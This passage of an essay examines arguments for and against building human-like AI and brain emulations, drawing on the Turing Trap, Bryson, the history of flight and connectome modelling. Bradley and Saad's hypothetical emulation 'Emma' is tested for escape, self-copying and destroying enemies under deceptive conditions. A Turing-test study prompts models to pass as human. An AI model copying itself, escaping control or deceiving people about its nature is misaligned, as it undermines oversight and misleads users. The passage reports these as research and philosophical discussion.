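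This argument is better than the other four, but it only supports building something less than a human-like machine. A machine that stands in for shoppers has to give the same spread of answers as they do, but its inner workings can be nothing like theirs. A machine that acts as a partner has to be predictable, but it doesn't have to be human-like. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that dogs do well on search-and-rescue teams.

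Bryson would also dispute the claim that likeness helps people predict machines. She thinks builders should avoid human-looking robots where they can, and should let owners see a robot's program as well as talk to it, so that owners think of it less as a person and understand it more accurately. Both sides could be right about different machines, since a human-like manner helps people predict a machine that reasons as its manner suggests, but misleads them about one that doesn't.

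### Could building one be wrong?

Dietrich and colleagues base their moral objection on the idea that motivation is part of intelligence. A motivated system has to register when things are going badly, which they call stress. A human-like system could also imagine the future, so it could be stressed by things that haven't happened, just as people dread an operation. They count this as suffering. If a machine can suffer, its welfare matters, and anyone who builds it as a worker or a specimen exposes it to harm for somebody else's benefit.

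The weakest step in the argument is from stress to suffering. By their own account, even bacteria register stress, yet few people worry that bacteria suffer. They also follow a theory that equates stress with uncertainty, but a weather-forecasting program can represent uncertainty without suffering. They claim only that nobody is entitled to rule out consciousness in a human-like machine in advance.

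The objection is stronger as an argument about risk. Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a system merits moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests that matter in their own right. If they are right, a builder can't answer the objection by saying nobody has proved machines can suffer.

### Bryson's servants

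In "Robots Should Be Slaves", Bryson uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and she thinks a robot can be a servant without being a person. Designers choose a robot's goals, and it can't mind frustration unless someone programs it to find frustration distressing. It could also detect and report ill treatment without suffering from it. She therefore says builders have a duty to make robots to which owners have no moral obligations. They should back up each robot's memory continuously and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

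Bryson's conclusion is about what people should build, so Dietrich and colleagues aren't quite fair to her when they say she just assumes that AIs will not be conscious. She did think it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) says that the artificial people in *Blade Runner* are modified clones, and that owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that societies construct their ethics as well as their machines, so the moral standing of AI is for them to decide rather than discover. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She and her critics agree, then, that nobody should build a human-like mind to do chores.

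Her solution works only if designers can leave suffering out. That may be possible for a household robot, but it is much harder for a brain emulation, because anyone who copies a whole brain without understanding it will also copy whatever makes the original suffer.

### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad use an imaginary emulation to show how safety can conflict with decent treatment. In their scenario, set in 2080, the company OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation, Emma, whose initial settings are mostly averages of the volunteers' scans. At first she barely functions. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic, and after roughly another million, she can think coherently.

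OpenMind then has to align her, or make her goals match human values. It lets her believe she has escaped and gives her what look like chances to copy herself or wipe out her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They put her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her values hold. Another ten million years pass for Emma, in just under two years of real time, before OpenMind lets customers use her.

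Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story:

- creating Emma for the company's purposes
- destroying many versions of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- giving her no say in the rules she lives under

Several of these are hard to avoid because they are also safety measures. A prisoner may behave well just to get out, and so might Emma. To find out whether she would still behave well when free, OpenMind has to convince her, falsely, that she already is.

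OpenMind might offer to compensate Emma with pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. Pleasures for a later Emma also do nothing for the versions OpenMind has deleted. The company might argue instead that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasoned that way, they would create the race they feared.

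Bradley and Saad's argument is harder to defend if Emma already exists and might kill millions, because testing her could then be the least bad thing to do. They reply that OpenMind can hardly plead self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. Their argument is therefore strongest against creating Emma at all. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems, though they don't say that ethical alignment is impossible.

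The philosopher Steve Petersen accepts that artificial people could have the same moral standing as humans, but he argues that it would be permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. In a thought experiment that Bradley and Saad discuss, he imagines a machine that makes such people to order. Bradley and Saad reply that OpenMind can't write Emma's values directly into her. It has to shape them through long training, and she can't have consented in advance to the training that taught her to consent.

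Emma isn't strictly a whole brain emulation, which would model one particular brain. A faithful copy of a single adult would start with that adult's memories and values and might skip the millions of years of confusion, but many of the other problems would remain. If the copy of the woman who found the wallet is conscious, engineers who run her morning a thousand times will deceive her about where she is each time, and perhaps delete her each time too. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of a paper by Anders Sandberg of Oxford, lists similar puzzles, such as what happens if you "kill" one version of an emulation and leave others running. Sandberg thinks modellers urgently need safeguards against software suffering.

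Nobody has emulated a human brain, so for now these are warnings. But Bradley and Saad found a passing remark in a 2024 simulation study of brain networks in Parkinson's disease that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limits. Treating interventions as unlimited is probably harmless for a model so far from a whole person, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to a complete emulation.

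### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's objection would hold even if machines felt nothing. He distinguishes machines that substitute for workers by doing their existing tasks from machines that complement workers by letting them do new things. Both can make an economy richer, but substitutes weaken workers' bargaining power, while complements strengthen it.

Suppose a bakery earns £300 a day with one baker and a new oven. If the oven is useless without the baker, the owner loses the whole £300 if she leaves, so she can bargain for a good share of it. Now suppose the baker works with a baking robot instead, and the bakery still earns £300, but the robot would earn £250 by itself. If she leaves, the owner loses only £50, so he has no reason to pay her more than that.

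Brynjolfsson fears that the same thing could happen across a society. A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position if the owners later changed their minds. He calls this the Turing Trap. Knowledge in a worker's head gives her some power because no one else can own it, but once it is in a machine, someone can buy, move and accumulate it.

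Brynjolfsson also thinks substituting machines for workers is unambitious. If Daedalus, the legendary craftsman, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots, but their medical treatment would still have included bloodletting. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods. He cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

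Businesses automate anyway, partly because automating one task at a time is easier than reorganising a firm. Taxes also encourage automation. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wants to remove such incentives without slowing technology down.

Brynjolfsson's argument about substitution is persuasive, but substitution is different from human-likeness. Until the 1960s, "computers" were people, mostly women, who did calculations for a living. The machines that replaced them work nothing like a person doing sums. The predictable partner that Ying and colleagues want would be human-like, yet it would complement people. Brynjolfsson says he means human-like AI rather than human-level AI, but in his account a machine weakens workers by matching their performance, however it does so.

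*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and "empirically undertested". Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of just installing robot cashiers. The 2025 paper asks in reply whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and blames an economic system that concentrates wealth rather than the Turing test. The criticism is a good one, because a machine can help customers and put a bookseller out of work at the same time. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that the distinction is trickier in practice than in theory.

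Evidence from 2025 is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from the largest US payroll company. After allowing for changes at individual firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, as the Turing Trap predicts. But pay had hardly changed, and weaker bargaining power ought to lower it. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, so the study would have missed any later effects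 of more capable systems.

### Is human intelligence a definite target?

Even if builders could answer all these objections, they would still have to decide which human to imitate. They presumably want human intelligence at its best, but nobody is best at everything. A brilliant scientist may be bad at making decisions or caring for other people. The target would have to combine the strengths of many people, and Dietrich and colleagues doubt that such a combination makes sense. People differ widely in how they picture things, how they remember their own lives and how much they empathise with others.

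A typical person may be just as hard to find. Psychologists often describe personality using five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Suppose that you count as typical on a trait if you score within one standard deviation of the average, as about 68% of people do when scores follow a bell curve. If the traits were independent, the share of people who were typical on all five would be

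0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. With ten traits it would be about 2%. Real traits aren't fully independent, so the true figures would differ, but each added trait leaves fewer typical people.

Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* that there is no such thing as "the brain", since brains differ between species and between individuals. Any general principle that engineers take from brains therefore reflects a choice about what to measure and what to ignore. They also warn that engineers could copy the brain's limitations and biases along with its strengths.

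Human failings make human-like intelligence even harder to define as a goal. Dietrich and colleagues think that problems such as environmental degradation persist as much because of people's motivation and social life as their reasoning. An engineer could try to leave those failings out, but Dietrich and colleagues ask whether a society that refused to follow immoral leaders would still be recognisably human. If it wouldn't, then a machine with better morals than ours would at some point stop being human-like.

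These arguments are stronger against some goals than others. Variation among people is no problem for whole brain emulation, which copies one person, or for Ying and colleagues, who want a machine's answers to vary as a population's do. Human failings are a good reason not to treat human-like intelligence as a step towards AGI, but a psychologist building a model of the mind needs to include them. The arguments are strongest against the idea companies tend to rely on, that there is a single ideal of human intelligence that a machine either reaches or doesn't.

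*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to organising the whole field around AGI. It describes six traps in setting research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people think they share a goal because they use the same word. The paper proposes that researchers pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. A defender of AGI could reply that a vague goal can still inspire useful work, as the history of AI suggests. The paper also offers "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a goal if the field does want a single one, but this is at least as vague as AGI.

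### Complementing people

Dietrich and colleagues would replace the goal of copying people with the goal of making the most of what people can do together with machines unlike them. They write the combination as (HI, OI), where HI is human intelligence and OI is some other intelligence, which can be as simple as a notebook or as sophisticated as a colleague. People have hardly ever solved problems with their brains alone, so on this view AI continues a tradition that began with the hand axe.

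The machine's job is then to do what people do badly. An autopilot can monitor a flight for hours without tiring. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, finds patterns that no person could see. But a scientist who uses AlphaFold gives it a problem and waits for the answer, which works only if she can specify the problem fully in advance. Dietrich and colleagues think creative work may need closer collaboration, with people and machines agreeing on smaller goals as they go. That would require a machine to recognize when it needs help, explain what it is doing, and understand what its partners know and want.

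That last ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, brings back some of the human-likeness that the proposal was meant to avoid. Dietrich and colleagues even want machines that care about their partners' goals and their own. A machine that cares about its goals could presumably feel frustrated, so their moral objection might apply to it too. They recognize part of the difficulty, calling it ethically troublesome that people could switch off such a colleague whenever they disagreed with it. But they don't explain how to give a machine enough psychology to be a good colleague without making it able to suffer.

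Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, say that people learned to read one another under pressures such as the risk of ostracism and the need for companionship. They doubt whether a machine could gain this skill without some equivalent pressure. They suggest that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the ultimate engineering goal for AI, but they also tell engineers to take human biases seriously, because biases can foster trust and save time when people guess what others will do.

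Some of what Dietrich and colleagues wrote in 2024 about AI's abilities is now out of date. They called claims that AI had passed the Turing test laughable, less than a year before GPT-4.5 outscored real people at it. They said it was reasonably clear that no AGI existed, which Chen and colleagues now dispute. They also thought that countering people's resistance to evidence was far beyond the AI of the time. The next month, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo had reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. None of this refutes the moral objection, which matters more as machines become more capable.

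*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments to test whether people and machines do better together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the machine and to hurt when the machine was better. Most of the experiments tested fairly simple arrangements, such as a person deciding after seeing a program's recommendation, rather than the close collaboration that Dietrich and colleagues have in mind. But if the pattern holds, once machines overtake people at a task, adding a person will be more likely to make the result worse.

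## Does engineering advance by copying nature?

An engineer who only wants useful machines might still copy the brain, because brains work. But in both flight and AI, engineers have gained much more from a few principles they found in animals than from reproducing an animal's parts. Critics of copying often overstate this point by saying that people tried for centuries to fly by imitating birds and succeeded only once they stopped.

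### Beaks and feathers

Early builders of flying machines gave them beaks and flapping wings. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, think this was reasonable at the time, because nobody knew how birds stayed up and copying as much of a bird as possible could at least show which parts mattered.

Critics of merely replicating the brain argue that progress in flight came when builders stopped imitating birds and worked on separate problems. The Wright brothers worked on lift, power-to-weight ratio, sideways balance and steering one at a time. They used whatever helped, including box kites, launch catapults and upright fins, which birds don't have.

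Hayes and Ford also claim that people learned how birds fly by building machines unlike birds. A living wing bends and changes shape too much to suggest the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift. Experimenters found the airfoil by testing artificial wings, and after that anyone could recognise it in a gull's wing. If that is right, a machine unlike a brain might likewise teach us more about brains than a copy would.

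Paul Armer of RAND made the comparison long before their article, in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", an essay that Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman included in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*. Armer thought of intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions. On that view, a machine can beat people at arithmetic and lose to them at conversation, just as an aircraft can fly faster than a sparrow but can't land on a twig.

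### What the Wrights took from birds

In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The Wrights' aircraft balanced in much the same way, with cables that twisted the wings. But in a 1941 letter, Orville Wright said he couldn't think of anything they had learned first from birds. He said they had worked out a principle and then watched to see whether birds used it. He compared this to watching a magician, whose trick you can spot only once you know how it is done. Wilbur wrote much closer to the events, but the brothers had already flown a kite with twisting wings by then, so we can't tell from his letter whether the observation or the idea came first.

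The curve of the airplane wing came partly from birds, so the airfoil owes more to nature than Hayes and Ford allow. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, studied storks and measured the lift of curved surfaces like their wings. He published the results in 1889 in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The Wrights started from his figures, came to doubt them, and built a wind tunnel in 1901 to make their own measurements.

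In an essay excerpted in *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), Rodney Brooks complains instead that aircraft fly faster and further than birds but haven't given people personal flight. Nobody can fly up and perch in a tall tree, or take off without a large, noisy machine. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he writes. Brooks accepts that a machine could reach human-level intelligence without working as people do, but he expects there is a lot left to learn from people because they are the only example we have.

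Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch. In 2021 William Roderick, Mark Cutkosky and David Lentink reported a four-rotor drone that can, using legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's. Its rotors aren't based on birds, and the engineers copied the falcon only for perching, which rotors couldn't do.

### Is there a theory of lift for intelligence?

Aircraft designers can calculate the lift of a wing as

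L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing, and C is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. If you double the speed and change nothing else, you get four times the lift. The formula applies to metal and feathers alike, which is why it can explain a gull as well as an airliner.

Hayes and Ford propose that computer science supplies the equivalent theory for thought. That theory applies to both brains and machines, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, a laptop can compute anything computable, within the limits of its resources, and nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason.

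A closer match may be the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its builders increase its size, its training data and the computation they use to train it. Engineers can therefore estimate how well a model will predict text before they build it, much as the Wrights could estimate a wing's performance from their wind-tunnel figures. But the laws cover only this error in language models, and no one can apply them to a brain.

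Engineers can build things before the theory behind them is complete. The Wrights flew in 1903, while Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were still working out the mathematics of lift. But an incomplete theory of intelligence makes it harder to tell which features of the brain a machine would need to copy and which it could leave out.

Brooks draws a gloomier conclusion from flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares deep learning to the light engine that made powered flight possible, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better aircraft will never get there, because that takes rockets, which depend on different principles. Chen and colleagues, who think AI has already reached human level, would reject the comparison. Brooks admits that he held his view before he looked for an analogy, which is a good reason to treat all these analogies as illustrations of a view rather than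 evidence for it.

### The Turing test as a research goal

Hayes and Ford see the Turing test as AI's version of the artificial bird. They say that trying to pass the test is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

They also think the Turing test is a badly designed experiment. A machine passes if the judge finds no difference between it and a person, but the judge may have missed a difference by asking the wrong questions. The test also can't measure partial progress, because the judge will usually detect a program that seems human in only nine remarks out of ten.

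Hayes and Ford's most serious objection is that the Turing test rewards pretence. At the Loebner competition, which is based on the test, the winning program sometimes made deliberate typing errors, then backspaced and corrected them at a human typist's speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford conclude that the test calls for "an artificial con artist", and that a program's most useful abilities are often the inhuman ones it would have to hide.

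The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, a longtime defender of Turing, stresses in her encyclopedia article *The Turing Test* (2024) that he offered success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think, since it may think in some unhuman way. She adds that the test needn't be all-or-nothing, because experimenters can make it easier or harder by changing the age or verbal ability of the human player. She says that whether the test is too narrow depends on whether people are just one example of thinking or the standard for it, as a metal bar in Paris once was for the metre.

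Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, also rejects the usual view that Turing equated intelligence with behaviour. If he had, he could have set the machine problems and marked the answers, without deception or a human rival. In 1948 he called intelligence an "emotional concept", and said that whether we find something intelligent depends as much on our state of mind as on the thing. Proudfoot compares this to a theory of colour on which something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average questioner in an unrestricted game.

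People, including AI researchers, readily see minds in machines. *Anthropomorphism and AI* (Proudfoot, 2011) presents the Turing test as a remedy, since a judge who has to choose between a hidden human and a hidden machine can't simply give the machine the benefit of the doubt. This would explain why the test includes a human contestant.

Proudfoot is persuasive about what Turing meant, but she mostly defends the test as a way to recognise thinking. Hayes and Ford mainly object that the test is a poor goal for research, and someone could agree with both.

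### What happened when a machine passed

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives some evidence on whether engineering advances by copying nature. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

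Jones and Bergen gave two of the models two sets of instructions. Both sets included background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. In the longer set, they also told the model to impersonate a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who is into video games. The model was to use some slang, leave out apostrophes, never end a sentence with a full stop, and mostly keep its replies under five words.

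| System | Judged human with the persona | Judged human without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models, so the table shows what a well-chosen persona can do rather than a typical one.

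The results support Hayes and Ford on the central point. The instructions told the model that it did "not have expansive world knowledge", and such knowledge is the sort of talent Hayes and Ford said a contestant would have to hide. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. They most often explained their verdicts by style or the flow of the conversation, but they were more likely to be right when they picked someone as human for not knowing something. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

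They don't accept that the model won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that a clumsy style can lose a game, but the machine has to seem more human than an actual person to win one. That's fair, though the person had only a few minutes of chat to seem human.

The experiment also answers part of the complaint about looking for a difference and finding none. ELIZA did much worse than chance, so interrogators weren't just guessing. A perfect imitation of a person would have scored 50%, but GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so interrogators were detecting a difference between it and the people, and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The year before, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had run an easier version with one hidden player at a time. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but real people 67% of the time.

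Proudfoot's reading accommodates the persona surprisingly well. If passing is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, GPT-4.5's failure without the persona is no evidence that it doesn't think. But on this reading, anyone who counts these short chats as a proper test has to accept that GPT-4.5 thinks, even though its passing depended heavily on a description of a teenager.

### What AI has taken from biology

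Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, have the clearest biological origins. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle and position. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to a particular angle but kept responding when the edge shifted slightly. They suggested that each complex cell combined signals from several simple cells.

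Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a pattern-recognising network he described in 1980. It alternates layers that detect features with layers that tolerate shifts in their position. A row of pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 illustrates the idea. A detector that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the edge. If the edge moves one place to the right, the detector gives 0, 0, 0, 9, 0. A unit in the next layer that outputs the largest of these values gives 9 both times.

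In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used back-propagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten postcodes. They kept the general plan of the cat's visual system but changed the details to suit a computer. Each detector used the same weights everywhere in the image, so 64,660 connections needed only 9,760 adjustable numbers. A brain has no obvious way to share weights this way, because each of its connections is a separate piece of tissue.

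Something like the story of the gull's wing later happened with artificial neural networks. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system, though no one had designed the networks to match those neurons. The resemblance has limits, however. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later found that such networks tended to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, whereas people recognised it as a cat.

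Learning from reward has a longer and more tangled history. Psychologists who studied conditioning in animals had proposed that an animal learns when a reward surprises it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, developed this into a method called temporal-difference learning. After each step, the program calculates its surprise as

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward it has just received and V is the amount of reward it expects from a situation onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program then raises or lowers V(now) by a fraction of δ.

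Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a monkey gets some juice worth 1, and take γ as 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With practice, V(light) rises to 1. The light arrives without warning, so it now gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys, from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons fired when the monkeys got unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal instead, and when the juice didn't come they briefly fell silent. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match in 1997. Neuroscientists still debate it, and in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported mouse experiments that they thought a different theory of dopamine explained better. Whichever theory is right,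 computer scientists had given neuroscientists a precise hypothesis, drawn from studies of animal behavior rather than from copying neurons.

Back-propagation trains nearly all of today's large networks. Crick raised objections to it as an account of the brain, and another is that it uses each connection's strength in both directions. If neuron A excites neuron B through a connection of strength 2, back-propagation multiplies B's error by 2 to work out A's share of it. Connections between neurons mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need a separate return path whose strength matched the original's every time it changed.

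Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that a network could still learn when they gave the return path fixed random strengths, because the forward connections gradually adapted to them. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several brain-friendly methods did much worse than back-propagation on harder image-recognition tasks. Dietrich and colleagues mention predictive coding as a more brain-like scheme, in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of its neighbour and learns from the mistakes. Work of this kind shows that brains could do something similar to back-propagation, but it is far from showing that they do.

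The transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes almost nothing from biology beyond the artificial neuron. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. Its main operation, attention, compares every word in a passage with the others and blends information from the most relevant ones. The name comes from psychology, but engineers developed the operation to improve translation and make good use of chips that do many calculations at once. As with dopamine, the link to the brain was found after the engineering was done, when James Whittington and colleagues identified a mathematical relationship between a modified transformer and models of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

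### The Bitter Lesson and the reply from neuroscience

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued from this history that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but in the long run general methods that can use more computation do better. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton thought researchers should build machines that can discover things as people do, rather than build in what people have discovered.

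Sutton was mostly criticizing researchers' ideas about how they themselves think, so his lesson counts more directly against Newell and Simon's approach than against Rosenblatt's. He even lists convolution among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems kept. In a reply, "A Better Lesson", Brooks pointed out that a person had to put convolution there because the networks hadn't learned that an object is the same wherever it appears. Sutton's view gained some support in 2020, when Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough pictures.

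Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers argued in 2023 that AI research still has a great deal to learn from brains, particularly about the skills people share with other animals, such as moving through an unfamiliar place and coping with unexpected events. These skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and animals use very little energy to perform them. Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare an artificial animal with a living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Hayes and Ford had already suggested in 1995 that building a machine with the abilities of a dog would be an interesting challenge.

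Zador and colleagues could be right about this even if Sutton is too. A general method may eventually learn whatever evolution built in, but an engineer without enough data or computation for that would benefit from a shortcut.

So far, borrowing principles from nature has worked much better than copying its parts. The ideas engineers took from the visual cortex and from animal learning were simple enough to write down in a few lines, and engineers changed them freely. But nobody has yet had a complete brain to copy, so we can't conclude from this record that a complete copy would fail. The record also comes from people who wanted working machines. Hayes and Ford's excuse for the early bird-builders still holds for someone who wants to understand the brain and doesn't yet know which parts matter. Copying everything could be a sensible way to begin, as long as the builder then starts removing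 parts.

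## How much of a brain can be copied today?

Nobody has yet copied a whole brain closely enough for the copy to behave like the original, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fruit fly, and a model built from the fly's wiring predicts some of its reflexes well. In mice and people, they have mapped only tiny pieces of brain tissue.

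*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

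### Mapping, recording and running

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows how many synapses, or points of contact, any two neurons share, but very little of the chemistry that makes a synapse strong or weak.

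Recording has to happen while the animal is alive. The usual method for large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. It typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron produces when it fires. Electrodes catch individual spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once.

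To run a model, programmers turn the map into equations, adjust the equations to fit the recordings, and connect them to a simulated or robotic body. The body matters because an animal's movements change what it senses next.

The table shows how far mapping and recording had got by late 2025, mostly according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
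| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | complete | about half of all neurons |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | tiny areas, in hospital patients |

The brain of the woman who found the wallet is far down this table. Nobody can map its wiring while she is alive, and nobody could have recorded all its activity just before she noticed the wallet.

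### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of all 302 neurons in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They had traced the neurons by hand through electron-microscope photographs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total. Researchers now have about ten complete maps of the worm's nervous system, covering both sexes and several ages.

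Forty years after the first map, computer models of the worm can reproduce simple behaviours such as crawling. But when Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons one at a time in living worms in 2023, the other neurons often didn't respond as expected from the wiring. This is partly because worm neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapses. The worm is therefore the clearest evidence that a complete connectome isn't enough to emulate a brain.

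### A fly's neurons as equations

Most models built from a connectome use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if the total gets high enough. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used 127,400 of them to model the brain of a fruit fly. Each neuron follows two equations:

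dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the push from recent inputs. The voltage leaks back towards rest at a speed set by T (20 milliseconds), and the push fades at a speed set by τ (5 milliseconds). When an upstream neuron fires, there is a short delay, and then g rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two neurons if the upstream neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 mV, and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

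Suppose a resting neuron receives a spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps to 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV, so its voltage starts to rise at

(27.5 − 0) / 20 = 1.375 mV per millisecond

After a tenth of a millisecond, the voltage has risen by about 0.14 mV, to −51.86 mV, and g has faded to about 26.95 mV. The computer then repeats the calculation with the new values. The voltage peaks at −47.7 mV about 9 milliseconds after the input arrives, and the neuron doesn't fire. To fire, it would have needed 162 synapses, or a second upstream neuron firing at nearly the same time.

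Shiu and colleagues took almost every number in the model from the connectome or earlier studies. The exception is the 0.275 mV, which they chose so that a strong taste of sugar would make a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

### Is the fly model 91% or 95% accurate?

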